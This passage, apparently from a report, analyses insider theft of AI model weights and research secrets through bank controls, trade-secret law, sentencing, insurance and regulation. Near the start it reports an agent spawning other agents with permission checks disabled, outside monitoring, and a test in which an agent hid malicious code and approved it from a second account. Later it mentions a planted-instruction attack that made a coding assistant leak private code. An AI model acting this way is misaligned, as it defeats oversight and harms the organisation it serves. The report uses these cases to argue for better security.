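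AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, add a new way around the controls. According to rud.is, an Anthropic employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster of computers with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led the agent to start other agents with their permission checks switched off. Automated monitoring covered neither the employee's AI use nor the extra agents. The company noticed only because one of the agents deleted many jobs, apparently by mistake. If the agent had copied something instead, the company might not have noticed. It has since added controls that would very probably have blocked the extra agents.

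An AI agent can also pose as the second person in a two-person approval. In a July 2026 test by the UK government's AI Security Institute, an agent hid malicious code in a proposed change to a real open-source project, then approved the change from a second account it controlled. Requiring two accounts is therefore weaker than requiring two people. Physical security keys help if each approval requires someone to touch the key and the company knows who holds each one.

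### Collusion

Two people who agree to steal can defeat dual control, and a larger group can defeat most separations of duty. In the ACFE data, frauds by three or more people had a median loss of $324,000, compared with $55,000 for someone acting alone. Larger thefts may need more people, which probably explains part of the difference. But a group can also take more because its members would otherwise check one another.

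A rough calculation shows why dual control is still worth having. Suppose 50 people can request access to weights, and each has a one in 1,000 chance of being willing to steal in a given year. The chance that at least one is willing is about one in 20. The chance that at least two are willing is about one in 850, if their willingness is independent.

Thieves often don't act alone. In 21 of the 48 thefts of intellectual property studied at Carnegie Mellon, the main thief was an "Ambitious Leader" who recruited others. An accomplice may not know he is helping a thief. While Ding was in China, another Google employee scanned his badge for him, and a person who would do that for a colleague might also approve an access request without asking many questions.

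Clark and Wilson suggested choosing at random the people who carry out a sensitive operation, so that colluders could succeed only by luck. Suppose a thief has one accomplice among 20 possible approvers. He is sure to get approval if he can choose the approver, but if the system chooses at random, he has a 1 in 20 chance of getting his accomplice and otherwise must give his false reason for the request to an honest colleague. He could withdraw the request and try again, but repeated withdrawals are easy to spot. Random choice works less well in a small team, where the only people who understand the request may be two close friends.

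### What the controls cost research

Controls on model weights slow down honest researchers. Suppose 50 researchers each make two requests a week, and each request takes a colleague ten minutes to review and the researcher an hour of waiting. Reviews then take about 17 hours a week and waiting takes up to 100, although researchers can do other work in the meantime. If an approved program handles 95 of the 100 requests without giving anyone the weights, reviews take less than an hour a week. Building the program takes engineering time, but it makes the strict rule much less burdensome.

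People who study how a model works internally will find this hardest, because they need its internal state as well as its answers. If a model has 100 layers and produces 10,000 numbers in each layer for every token, at one byte each, then recording its internal state takes a megabyte per token, or a gigabyte for a text of 1,000 tokens. Moving a gigabyte out at 100 kilobytes a second takes nearly three hours. These researchers would have to do their analysis inside the protected environment, with whatever tools the company has approved there.

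Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect security to conflict with productivity more sharply for research knowledge than for weights, because staff use that knowledge during far more of the working day. In its scaling policy, Anthropic says that work towards its safety and security goals can be "at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities". A company that delays its researchers may lose ground to a rival that does not, and nobody can point to the thefts the delays prevented. *Closing the AI Security Gap* suggests regularly surveying staff about how security measures would affect their work, and designing the measures around the answers.

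Inconvenience also weakens the controls. A researcher who waits an hour for every approval will ask for standing access, and a manager with a deadline has reason to grant it. A reviewer with 30 pending requests may stop reading them. Each exception seems reasonable when someone makes it, but after enough of them the company is again trusting whoever holds the password. Giving every exception an expiry date and a named owner would at least force someone to decide whether it is still necessary.

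## Research knowledge that employees carry in documents and in their heads

A 500-word description of a training method takes up about three kilobytes. With an egress limit of 100 kilobytes a second, sending out a terabyte of model weights would take 116 days, but the description could be sent out in three hundredths of a second. An employee could also read it to someone over the phone in about four minutes.

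The comparison with a bank is weakest for this kind of knowledge. A teller who takes more cash steals more money, so the bank can limit its loss by limiting how much she handles. But the length of a memo is a poor guide to its value. A memo explaining how to train a model with half the usual computation would save about $100 million for a competitor planning to spend $200 million on training, and would probably help with the competitor's next model too.

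A researcher who resigns can return his laptop, as a teller returns her keys and cash drawer, but he still knows the method. *Can't Get It out of My Head* (Murphy, 2023) quotes a 1911 New York court that said it had no power to make a man who changes employers "wipe clean the slate of his memory".

### How RAND questioned its experts

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues based their report on protecting algorithmic insights mainly on the judgement of 20 specialists. Ten came to a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, and ten contributed in writing. The researchers also interviewed eight experts for 45 minutes each.

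The experts judged which routes each of RAND's five classes of attacker could use to steal insights. The researchers combined the answers into scores from 1 to 5 and compared these scores with the experts' view of the defences. A large gap suggested that a draft security level was too weak or too strict, and the researchers used the gaps to adjust the levels.

The final list has 44 routes, 38 of them from RAND's earlier study of model weights. The six new ones are watching or listening from outside the building, hiding a recorder inside it, reading a screen over someone's shoulder, drawing a secret out in conversation, learning it from a former employee, and planting training data that makes a model leak secrets later. Five of the six can work without access to the company's computers.

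Most of the specialists came from security. Only one had expertise in AI research and only one in AI safety, so the group was better placed to judge attackers than how much a rule would burden a laboratory. The scores are also opinions about what attackers could do and don't measure how often insights leak by each route.

### Recruitment and careless talk

The experts consistently worried most about human intelligence, meaning the collection of secrets from people. An attacker might bribe a researcher, blackmail him, start a romance with him or train an agent to pass the company's job interviews. The attacker might also draw out secrets in conversation. At a conference dinner, for example, a stranger could remark that the researcher's company must still be using an old training method, and the researcher might correct him. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that AI researchers value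 open discussion and may not know which technical details are secret.

Criminal penalties and checks on honesty do little to prevent careless talk like this, so companies have to rely more on training. The company may also be unable to tell an accidental disclosure from a paid one, because a researcher who took money for the conversation could later say he had only been indiscreet.

The experts thought that even amateurs could exploit former employees, since success depends mostly on the company's mistakes. Reading other people's screens is also easy. In 2016 experiments cited in the RAND report, testers posing as intruders at 46 companies in eight countries captured sensitive information by sight in 91% of attempts, about half of them within 15 minutes.

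### Internal AI assistants

An AI coding assistant can reveal secrets without anyone intending it. Suppose a company lets its assistant search all its code. When an engineer who prepares training data asks it to finish a program, it may suggest lines from the training team's private files. The engineer has never opened those files, and the log may show only that the assistant did. If he then took the method in those lines to a competitor, he could argue under the Van Buren ruling that he had not entered any part of the system that was off limits to him.

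Outsiders can exploit the same weakness. In 2025, security researchers demonstrated CamoLeak, an attack that used planted instructions to make GitHub's Copilot Chat leak code and passwords from private projects.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend at level 2 that companies review any use of secret research as training data and keep the resulting models inside the same security boundary as the research. At level 4 they would ban coding assistants that send code to outside vendors. A company can also give an AI assistant only the permissions of the person using it. This works if the assistant looks files up, but an assistant trained on secret files has learned their contents, so the company might need a separate one for each compartment.

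### Compartments at each security level

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat compartmentalization as the main defence for insights and explain it with an invented example. One team at an AI company has a training recipe that saves a lot of computation. Dr. Chen, on another team, needs to know how the recipe's efficiency depends on the mix of data so that she can decide which data to collect next. Each level in the table adds to the ones above it.

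| Level | Division of knowledge | Some other measures for staff | What Dr. Chen gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None; every employee's login opens every team's files | Confidentiality agreements that cover insights | The full recipe |
| 2 | Managers share research with those who need it | Security training; formal exit procedure | A summary from the team's leader |
| 3 | Named compartments with access lists that computers enforce | Background screening; no personal devices or removable drives | A summary without the techniques, sent through a logged channel |
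| 4 | Separate encryption keys for each compartment | Two people needed to open the most sensitive material; limits on travel and remote work | A summary that two people approve, with a hidden marker unique to her |
| 5 | Separate buildings; staff belong to one top compartment only | Government clearance or its equivalent; no remote work; possibly housing on site | A summary that two people carry over on a storage device |

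Dr. Chen can do her job at every level. Someone who steals her password gets the recipe at level 1, but at level 3 gets only a description of how the recipe responds to different data.

Dividing knowledge among employees gives less protection against theft by the people who wrote the recipe, because they know all of it. A company also cannot usefully divide an idea that fits into a few sentences. The method suits a large body of know-how, such as a training process with many separate tricks.

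Even then, compartmentalization protects better against one dishonest person than against a competitor that keeps hiring. If 200 researchers and the company's secrets are divided equally among ten compartments, one researcher who leaves takes a tenth of the secrets. If five leave at random for the same competitor, together they will know the secrets of roughly four compartments on average, and 20 will know those of almost nine.

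### Whether the cost to research is justified

The experts largely agreed on levels 1 and 2, which are good ordinary security, and on the need for compartments. Level 3 would be noticeable, but Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think it is within the range of what defence contractors already do.

The experts disagreed about the higher security levels. Those from conventional cybersecurity doubted that soundproof rooms and shielding against stray radio signals were worth the money, while most of those with an intelligence background thought these measures were essential against states. Rules that slow down research were also highly controversial. Most people on both sides accepted that the threat was real and that strict security would be expensive, but they disagreed about whether a particular company's secrets were worth the disruption.

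RAND leaves that decision to the companies. Level 5 would especially hinder AI research, which often advances when somebody combines ideas from different fields. For example, a researcher must know about both a data-cleaning trick and an unstable architecture to see that one would fix the other. Facilities for the top levels can take years to build, and some insights stay valuable for only a few weeks, so a company would need to expect a long series of valuable secrets to justify the investment.

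### General skill and remembered secrets

Departing employees may use the general knowledge and skill they gained in a job, but not their employer's trade secrets. *Total Recall*, a commentary by the law firm Steptoe, says that a person can misappropriate a trade secret just by remembering it, and that trade secrets are hard to tell apart from general knowledge.

An engineer who has learned to recognise when a training run is about to fail may use that skill at any employer. The exact settings that fixed his employer's last model are probably a trade secret. Knowledge of failures is harder to classify, because an engineer who knows that his old company spent months on an approach that didn't work can't reasonably be expected to recommend it to his new one.

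Client lists are the closest old precedent for remembered secrets. Martin, a pension analyst in Ohio who had not signed a non-compete agreement, left Al Minor & Associates to start a competing business and used client information he remembered to win 15 of its clients. According to Employer Law Report's *A Case of Mind Control* (2008), the Ohio Supreme Court ruled unanimously that a confidential client list is protected even if the former employee only remembers it. Washington's Supreme Court took the same view in 1999, though Carlson (2019), in *Trade Secret Law*, notes that a New York court, also in 1999, was reluctant to protect customer names at all.

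Supporters of treating memorized information as a trade secret argue that a person with a photographic memory should not be free to do what a person with a photocopier may not. But York University's *Ohio Supreme Court Holds that Retained Memory Can Constitute a Trade Secret* points out that people cannot erase what they learned in their last job. Client lists are easier to litigate than research, because Al Minor could count the clients it had lost, while an AI company usually cannot see how a competitor trains its models.

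### Non-competes and inevitable disclosure

Employers would rather not have to prove what someone remembered and used. One way to avoid this is a non-compete agreement, in which the employee promises not to work for a competitor for a set time after leaving. Another is the doctrine of inevitable disclosure, under which a court may bar a person from a job because he could not do it without using his former employer's secrets.

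Ohio judges came close to the doctrine in the 1960s, when an engineer named Wohlgemuth left B.F. Goodrich for a competitor, Latex. FisherBroyles (2026), a law firm, reports that the appeals court restricted what he could reveal, even though there was no evidence he had disclosed anything. The order let him keep the new job.

William Redmond, the defendant in *PepsiCo v. Redmond*, ran PepsiCo's business in California, which had revenues of more than $500 million a year. In November 1994 he accepted a job at Quaker Oats, which owned the sports drink Gatorade, but told colleagues that he was still deciding. PepsiCo feared he would use what he knew about its prices, promotions and plans for 1995. The federal appeals court in Chicago compared PepsiCo to a coach whose player joins the other team, "playbook in hand", just before the big game, and agreed that Redmond would inevitably rely on that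 knowledge.

The court said that taking a similar job with a competitor would not be enough to justify an order against Redmond. PepsiCo won because he knew particular plans and because the trial judge did not trust him, when his own word would have been the only practical check on his conduct. The order kept him out of the job for about five and a half months, through May 1995, and permanently barred him from disclosing the secrets. On this reasoning, a researcher who joins a competitor would be at some risk of a similar order if they know the recipe for their former employer's unreleased model, but not merely because they are good at training models.

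California, where several leading AI developers are based, rejects both methods. Section 16600 of the state's business code voids any contract that restrains someone from "engaging in a lawful profession, trade or business", according to FindLaw's *Trade Secret Developments in California*. Since 2024 the state has also applied the ban to agreements signed elsewhere. In 2002 a state appeals court rejected inevitable disclosure in a case about Douglas Whyte, a senior salesman who had left the lock maker Schlage. He had kept attending important meetings there after accepting a job with a competitor, according to WilmerHale's *Narrowing of Trade Secret Protection under California Law*.

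California employers cannot get around the state's ban on noncompetes with a very broad confidentiality agreement. Richard Brown worked for TGS, a firm that traded shares using statistical methods, and had agreed to secrecy terms so broad that the court thought they would keep him out of the securities business permanently. In 2020 the court called the terms a "de facto noncompete", as Littler's *Rare Occurrence* reports, and threw out an award to TGS of more than $2 million. Agreements that name one compartment and its contents, such as RAND recommends at level 3, would probably have a better chance of being enforced.

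The Federal Trade Commission tried to ban most non-competes in 2024, but a judge in Texas struck down the rule before it took effect, and the agency dropped its appeal in September 2025. The law therefore still differs by state. A California employer can sue over stolen secrets but can seldom keep a researcher who has stolen nothing from joining a competitor, so it has a stronger reason to limit what its researchers learn while they work there.

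### Evidence on moving between employers

Ronald Gilson, an American law professor, argued in 1999 that California's rule helped Silicon Valley overtake the technology companies around Boston, because engineers spread ideas as they moved freely between jobs. The two regions differ in many other ways, so later researchers looked for places where the law had changed.

Michigan repealed its ban on non-competes in 1985, apparently by accident. Matt Marx, Deborah Strumsky and Lee Fleming (2009) used patent records to compare inventors there with inventors in states that kept their bans. Michigan inventors became about 8% less likely to change employers, and the effect was larger for people in narrow technical fields, where many AI researchers work. Hawaii banned non-competes for technology workers in 2015, and Natarajan Balasubramanian and colleagues (2022) found that job changes then rose by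 11% and the pay of new hires by 4%.

Andrea Contigiani, David Hsu and Iwan Barankay (2018) found that inventors' patenting worsened in states whose courts adopted the inevitable disclosure doctrine, compared with that of inventors elsewhere. Some of the decline may reflect companies keeping inventions secret instead of patenting them. They did not find that it came from ideas spreading less between employers, the mechanism Gilson's argument depends on.

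Evidence also supports employers, who seem to invest more in people and projects when they expect to keep them. Evan Starr (2019) compared states that do not enforce non-competes with states of average strictness, and found 14% more training but 4% lower wages in the stricter states. Jessica Jeffers (2024) found that after states tightened enforcement, established companies in knowledge-intensive industries invested more, but fewer new companies started up.

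None of these studies measured whether restraints stop secrets from leaking. They also treat the spread of ideas as a benefit, which may not hold for every AI technique. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues contrast methods that improve medical reasoning with methods that make it easier to build weapons of mass destruction. A non-compete restricts the movement of everything an employee knows, harmless or not, whereas a company can compartmentalize the dangerous method alone.

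### Exit procedures and paid leave

When an employee leaves, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend at level 2 that the company cut off his access, collect its devices, have him confirm that no data remains in personal accounts, and remind him of his continuing duties. A signed confirmation can be false, as Linwei Ding's affidavit to Google was. At level 4, guards may also search people leaving secure areas for drives, printouts and photographs, but none of these measures can remove a method that an employee remembers.

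An exit interview can clarify the boundary between trade secrets and general knowledge. If the company names the projects whose methods remain secret, a departing employee can't easily claim later that he thought those methods were general knowledge, and the company has some evidence that it took reasonable measures to protect them. A detailed list of secrets would be dangerous if it leaked, so the company could refer to compartments by their codewords. Honest employees also learn what they are free to use.

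Much of the American brokerage industry has agreed on such a boundary. Under an agreement that three large firms signed in 2004 and many others later joined, a departing broker may take only clients' names, addresses, phone numbers, email addresses and account titles. Firms that sign promise not to sue over that information, although some large ones, including Morgan Stanley, have since withdrawn. A client list is easy to divide this way, but two AI companies could not agree on which parts of a training method a departing employee may take without first describing the method to each other.

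Trading strategies are more like AI research. In April 2024 the trading firm Jane Street sued two former traders and their new employer, Millennium, over a strategy it considered secret. The traders denied using anything but their own skill and experience. Jane Street said it had noticed its profits falling, since two firms making the same trades compete for the same gains. An AI company whose training method has leaked has no such drop in profits to alert it. An owner who sues to protect a secret also risks exposing part of it. The case made public that Jane Street's strategy involved Indian options, which drew the attention of India's market regulator. Jane Street settled that December.

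Trading firms often pay departing staff to stay out of the market for months, a practice called garden leave, because trading strategies lose value quickly. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind was similarly paying some staff in Britain for up to a year while they could not join competitors. A contract clause imposing this restriction would probably be void in California.

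Paid leave suits secrets that go out of date, such as training methods. If a method lets its owner train a model with a third of the computation that competitors need, it is worth about a year's lead, because better algorithms have been cutting the computation needed roughly threefold each year. After six months of leave, competitors would need about 1.7 times as much computation as the owner, and after 12 months they would on average have caught up. If they could combine the secret method with their own improvements, however, it would still be useful to them when the researcher returned to work.

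## Punishment, recovery of losses, insurance and outside inspection

An employer that catches a thief can dismiss him, sue him, report him to the police or let him leave quietly. In the ACFE survey, 68% of perpetrators lost their jobs, but employers reported only 54% of cases to law enforcement, down from 69% in 2008 and the lowest share the survey has recorded. Of the reported cases, 72% ended in a conviction, two-thirds of them through a plea. Courts acquitted 2% of the defendants, and prosecutors declined 14% of the cases. About 39% of the frauds in the survey therefore led to a conviction. The share among all thefts must be lower, because the survey leaves out undiscovered frauds.

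Employers that did not report a case to the police most often thought internal discipline was enough (51%) or feared bad publicity (35%), and 20% had reached a private settlement. An AI company has the same reasons not to report a theft, and a trial might also expose part of its secret. Federal judges can seal evidence to protect trade secrets, but the company still has to trust the court's precautions.

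Punishment also depended on rank. Employers dismissed 75% of ordinary employees who committed fraud but only 52% of owners and executives, and 12% of owners and executives received no punishment.

Of the victims, 56% recovered none of their losses, 29% recovered part and 15% recovered all. Only a quarter sued, and 82% of those suits ended in a settlement or a judgment for the victim, but a judgment is hard to collect if the thief has spent the money.

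Unlike an embezzlement victim, a company whose files have been copied still has the original. The FBI may even seize the copy, but nobody can prove that it was the only one. Full recovery would mean restoring the company's exclusive control of the files, and no court can do that once a competitor has read them.

### How US judges turn a loss into a sentence

Federal judges start from a prison range recommended by the US Sentencing Commission's guidelines. They must consider the range but may depart from it. Guideline 2B1.1 covers larceny, embezzlement and trade-secret theft together, so the distinctions that freed Bazeley hardly matter at sentencing.

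The sentencing calculation usually begins at offence level 6 and rises with the loss. Under the table in force in 2025, a loss above $95,000 added 8 levels, one above $1.5 million added 16, and one above $150 million added 26. An embezzler who took $104,000, the median in the ACFE survey, would reach level 14, where the guidelines recommend 15 to 21 months for a first offender.

Some additions depend on the kind of theft. A thief who knew that a trade secret would leave the country receives two more levels, and one who meant to benefit a foreign government receives four. Abuse of a position of trust can add two, but the Commission's commentary excludes ordinary bank tellers because they have little professional discretion. An engineer in charge of a company's model weights would probably have enough discretion to qualify.

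The loss is the larger of what the victim lost and what the thief intended it to lose. For trade secrets, the commentary allows a judge to consider what the information cost to develop or how far the theft reduced its value. These amounts can differ widely, as in the case of Yihao Pu, who copied trading files from two firms that employed him and pleaded guilty. The trial judge put the loss at about $12 million, based on development costs, and sentenced him to three years. In 2016 a federal appeals court threw out the sentence because the judge had not found that Pu caused, or meant to cause, a loss of that size.

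### Putting a price on copied weights

Suppose that the engineer who uploaded his employer's weights file to a personal cloud account pleads not guilty and is convicted on one count, and that training the model cost $200 million. The table applies the 2025 guideline to four sets of invented facts, before any other adjustments.

| Measure of loss | Facts | Loss | Offence level | Recommended sentence |
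|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of development | The company spent $200 million on training | $200 million | 32 | 10 years, the legal maximum |
| Lost advantage | A competitor uses the copy for three months and takes $5 million of profit a month | $15 million | 26 | 63 to 78 months |
| Market price | A buyer has agreed to pay $2 million | $2 million | 22 | 41 to 51 months |
| Fall in value | Investigators find the copy before anyone uses it | None | 6 | 0 to 6 months |

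Development cost is the easiest measure of loss to prove, because the company has the invoices. But the company still has the model it paid for, and the figure stays the same even if that model is obsolete. Lost competitive advantage is closest to the harm the company suffers. To prove it, the company must find out what the competitor did with the model and separate the effect of the theft from ordinary competition.

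Closed weights have no open-market price because developers mostly sell the use of their models and keep the files. A thief in a hurry may sell his copy for a small fraction of what it is worth to the buyer. None of these measures of value includes the harm to other people if a criminal group or a hostile government runs the model without its safeguards.

Whatever the starting price, it falls quickly, because some developers let anyone download their models. Suppose that the best of these free models is about three months behind the best public closed ones. A buyer who only wants a capable model can then wait three months and get one free. What he should pay for a stolen copy is roughly

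*value = benefit per month × (months until an equal model is free − months needed to put the copy to work)*

If a released model has a lead of three months, a stolen copy benefits its buyer by $10 million a month, and setting it up takes one month, the copy is worth $20 million to the buyer on the day of the theft and nothing two months later. An unreleased model four months from launch has a lead of seven months, so a copy should be worth $60 million to the same buyer. *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models Is a National Security Priority*, an opinion column in The Cipher Brief, also treats the theft of unreleased models as the greater danger.

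The formula assumes that the free model is a full substitute, although it may be worse at the tasks the buyer cares about. The formula also fails for a buyer who wants one particular model. A foreign intelligence service might study stolen weights to find inputs that defeat a system its adversaries rely on, and that knowledge stays useful for as long as the adversaries use the system.

### The sentence of Chenguang Gong

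Nobody appears to have been sentenced for stealing frontier weights, so the best comparisons are thefts of other valuable files. Chenguang Gong joined a research company near Los Angeles in January 2023 to manage the design of infrared sensors for the US government. Some of the sensors detect missile launches from space. Between 30 March and 26 April, when the company dismissed him, he moved more than 3,600 files from his work laptop to three personal storage devices. He copied more than 1,800 of them after accepting a job at one of the company's main competitors, a pattern the CERT researchers often found.

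Gong pleaded guilty to one count of trade-secret theft, and a judge sentenced him in November 2025 to 46 months in prison. According to the Department of Justice's *Bay Area Man Sentenced to Nearly 4 Years in Prison*, the secrets were worth hundreds of millions of dollars. He had to pay a $100,000 fine and $77,408 in restitution, less than 0.04% of that value. The company still had its blueprints, so it probably had few losses of the kind that restitution covers.

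A loss of $200 million would have produced a recommended sentence of roughly six years or more, even after the usual reductions for a first offender who pleads guilty. Either the sentencing calculation used a much smaller loss or the judge went well below the recommended range. Gong's sentence was still almost four times as long as Ding's, which was a day short of a year. Gong's files concerned military equipment, and prosecutors presented his theft as the end of a long pattern of taking technology to benefit China's military. Two cases before different judges are too few to tell how much each of these facts mattered.

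### Fidelity bonds

Criminal sentences punish the thief, but banking also has rules and contracts that apply to the employer. One of the oldest is the fidelity bond, an insurance policy that repays an employer for money its own staff steal. American regulators expect banks to carry adequate bonds covering theft by their officers and employees. Federal pension law requires most people who handle a pension plan's money to have a bond worth at least 10% of what they handle, with the required amount normally capped at $500,000.

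The insurer has money at risk, so it asks about controls before it sells the policy. A bank without dual control or reconciliation may pay more or fail to get cover. Cover for an individual employee also commonly ends once the employer learns that he has acted dishonestly, so a bank that keeps a known thief usually bears any further losses he causes. Some employers evidently need this pressure. In the ACFE survey, 15% of perpetrators had already been disciplined for fraud, about two-thirds of them by the employer they went on to defraud.

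An AI company can buy a similar policy to protect its bank accounts, but ordinary crime policies commonly exclude trade secrets, such as model weights, and lost future income. Cyber insurance may pay to investigate a breach and restore systems, but it usually does not cover the lost value of a secret. Specialist insurers offer some cover for trade secrets, though no leading AI developer appears to have said publicly that it insures its weights.

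Insurers have good reasons not to cover the theft of model weights. They would have to pay for a loss that nobody can measure, and they would have very few customers to spread it over. Suppose one insurer covers five developers for $200 million each, and each has a 1% chance of a theft in any year. Premiums equal to the expected loss would total $10 million a year, so one theft would use up 20 years of premiums. A narrower policy might work better. It could cover the cost of investigating and suing, on condition that an outside inspector had checked the developer's access controls.

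When a bank's insurer replaces stolen money, this protects the depositors too, but insurance that covered an AI company's full loss would not help people harmed by the stolen model.

Shares that an employee has not yet earned can serve as a sort of deposit against theft. If his contract cancels them when he steals, the company can punish him even if it cannot find him. The loss may be large enough to matter to a well-paid engineer, although a buyer with enough money could compensate him for it.

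### The bar on bank jobs

Section 19 of the Federal Deposit Insurance Act bars anyone convicted of a crime of dishonesty or breach of trust from working at an insured bank without the regulator's consent. A bank that knowingly ignores the ban risks heavy fines. Congress relaxed the ban in 2022 for many older and minor offences. Regulators can also hold a hearing and remove a banker from the industry without a conviction. In the securities business, a firm that dismisses a broker must tell the industry's own regulator why, usually within 30 days, so other firms can find out before hiring the broker.

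No similar rule covers AI developers, and a researcher dismissed for copying files may be able to join another laboratory with nothing on his record. A criminal background check would not reveal the copying if his employer was among the 46% that never went to the police.

A bar would have affected only the later jobs of Ding and Gong. It would not have prevented their thefts, since neither is known to have had an earlier conviction. Between about 2014 and 2022, while working for other American companies, Gong repeatedly applied to Chinese government talent programmes, offering in one application to develop sensors for military night-vision goggles. Applying to such a programme is not in itself a crime, so a check of court records would not have revealed the applications.

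A register of suspected thieves would cover more people, but an unproven accusation from one company could end a researcher's career, because only a handful of companies train frontier models. Requiring a conviction, or at least a hearing with a right of appeal, would avoid most of this unfairness but miss everyone whose employer chose to settle quietly.

### Bank examinations and the rules for AI developers

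Government examiners inspect American banks every 12 to 18 months, and most banks are small and healthy enough to qualify for the longer interval. Examiners can read internal records, question staff, check whether people in sensitive posts took their two weeks away, and require the bank to correct any weakness they find. Regulators sometimes fine the victim as well. In the ACFE survey, 11% of organisations that had suffered asset misappropriation were fined in connection with the fraud.

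No government agency inspects the staff controls of AI developers in this way. The closest rules either call for developers to describe their controls or offer them optional help.

SB 53, California's 2025 act on frontier AI, requires large developers to publish their safeguards against the transfer of weights "by internal or external parties", but it sets no minimum level of protection. A developer could apparently comply while stating that its controls would not stop an engineer with access to the weights, as Anthropic in effect does in its standard. California can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation if a developer breaks its own published framework. An earlier draft would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement.

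The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, requires developers that sign its safety chapter to set a security goal that covers "non-state external threats, insider threats, and other expected threat actors". The code lists background checks for people who could read or change unreleased weights, and training in how to recognise insider threats. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused, but signatories can use the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which is binding. Under the Act, the European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

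The European code and California law also differ on what a developer must report after a theft. Signatories of the European code promise to report a serious security breach, including exfiltration of weights, to the EU's AI Office within five days. In California, the theft of weights counts as a reportable incident only if it results in death or injury. A developer that discovered that an employee had copied weights to his home computer would therefore have to report it in Europe, but probably not in California.

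The US government relies on cooperation, and companies can decline its help. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (June 2026) directs security agencies to form partnerships with "willing private-sector companies" to protect the most advanced AI. The help may include "assisting with personnel vetting", which could reveal things about an applicant that no commercial background check would find.

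An executive order from the same month also mentions "insider-risk" protections. As quoted by SiliconANGLE (2026), the phrase concerns the models that developers show the government before release, so it covers theft by officials, not by the developers' own staff. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) explains that a developer "may" give this access for up to 30 days. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, sees the June directives as a turn towards caution after the administration had left the industry largely alone. But testing a model's capabilities would not reveal who can copy it.

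In September the White House announced an executive order on "super intelligence" and an accord with the industry. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice-president praised the policy of working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Constantin notes that the government has tied the prosecution of the OpenAI engineer to a presidential memorandum on American leadership in superintelligence. Prosecuting an employee does not require the employer to keep better controls.

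| Source of pressure | What it provides on insiders | Who checks | Report of stolen weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank examination | Controls on staff in sensitive posts | Government examiners, every 12 to 18 months | Not applicable |
| SB 53 | Published practices against "internal or external parties" | The state, if it suspects a violation | Only after death or injury |
| EU code | Security goal covering "insider threats"; background checks | The EU's AI Office | Within five days |
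| June 2026 memorandum | Offer of help with "personnel vetting" | Nobody | None |

Defence contractors may be a better model than banks. A company that handles classified information must run an insider-threat programme, with a named senior official in charge, or risk losing its clearance. The memorandum mentions giving AI companies technical support like that given to defence suppliers, but does not make it conditional on running such a programme.

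### Independent security assessments

Developers can also hire their own inspectors. OpenAI and Anthropic both have SOC 2 reports, for which an accounting firm tests over several months whether a company's security controls worked as described. Business customers ask for these reports before handing over their data. The company helps decide which systems the auditor looks at, and a report on the systems that hold customer data need not cover the servers where researchers keep an unreleased model. The reports are usually available only to people who promise to keep them confidential.

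An assessment of defenses against insiders would have to include an attempted theft. The company could give a tester the ordinary access of a newly hired engineer and ask him to copy a dummy file as large as the weights. Within a few weeks he would find out whether the egress limit slows him down, whether a colleague approves a vague request and whether anyone contacts him about the copying. The result would be better evidence of SL3 than a list of installed measures, but no leading developer appears to have published the results of such a test by an outsider.

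Bank examiners have another advantage over a hired tester because the bank cannot replace them with someone more lenient. Earlier agreements that gave a US standards agency access to new Anthropic and OpenAI models had a weakness similar to that of hired testing. The agreements did not include every frontier developer or require the results to be made public, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

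### Certainty and severity of punishment

Research on deterrence suggests that long sentences are a poor substitute for this kind of inspection. Daniel Nagin concluded in a 2013 review that the chance of being caught discourages crime far more than the length of the sentence, though most of his evidence concerned policing and street crime. In a study that followed white-collar offenders convicted in US federal courts for more than ten years, David Weisburd, Elin Waring and Ellen Chayet (1995) found that those sent to prison reoffended about as often as similar offenders who were not. The study did not measure how many other people the sentences had discouraged.

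The restaurant study by Pierce and colleagues also suggests that monitoring can deter theft without harsh punishment, since theft fell after the software was installed even though managers rarely dismissed anyone. If this holds for engineers, a company would deter more theft by telling its staff that it checks a full year of transfers than by reminding them of the ten-year maximum sentence.

The chance of punishment is the product of the chances of discovery, reporting and conviction. If a company discovers 30% of thefts, and reporting and conviction rates match those in the ACFE survey, a thief has about a 12% chance of conviction. If half of all thieves leave for countries that will not extradite them, the average chance falls to about 6%. Doubling the discovery rate would double these chances, but doubling the maximum sentence would not change them.

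### Thieves who leave the country

The OpenAI engineer's case shows how little time there may be before a suspect leaves the country. According to ABC News' *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room planned to fly* (2026), prosecutors told the court that he had been "mere days" from leaving for Saudi Arabia, which has no extradition treaty with the United States. They said a Saudi military official had paid for his wife and son to fly out the day after his arrest. He denies planning to flee, and no court has decided whether he committed any offence. Prosecutors also said that a member of the Saudi royal family had repeatedly tried to recruit him for an AI venture, and that he had replied that he would not leave OpenAI until his shares vested. If this and the accusations against him are true, the shares kept him in his job but did not prevent the alleged offence.

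His lawyers answered that he had bought the family's tickets more than two weeks before the alleged installation, to spend his paternity leave in Saudi Arabia. He had lived in the United States for 15 years and had an interview for citizenship the next month.

In November prosecutors added that he had uploaded files to Dropbox and photographed confidential files, according to Moon (2026), *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government*. If he had permission to open those files, that part of the case would be much more like Ding's than the hidden recorder is.

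A state's support can weaken every part of the threat of punishment. A government can offer the thief a job, a home and money to replace his lost shares, and refuse to extradite him. It may also get him back after a conviction. Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer, received a 20-year sentence in 2022 for trying to steal aircraft-engine secrets with the help of an American company's employee. The United States reportedly released him in a prisoner exchange two years later.

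American officials can instead put pressure on whoever receives the files, as they did by sanctioning Ding's company. But they must know who has the files, and a foreign government's secret laboratory has little to fear from losing American investors. Against such a buyer, limiting how much data can leave the network or requiring a second person to approve transfers protects better than any penalty, because it can stop the theft.

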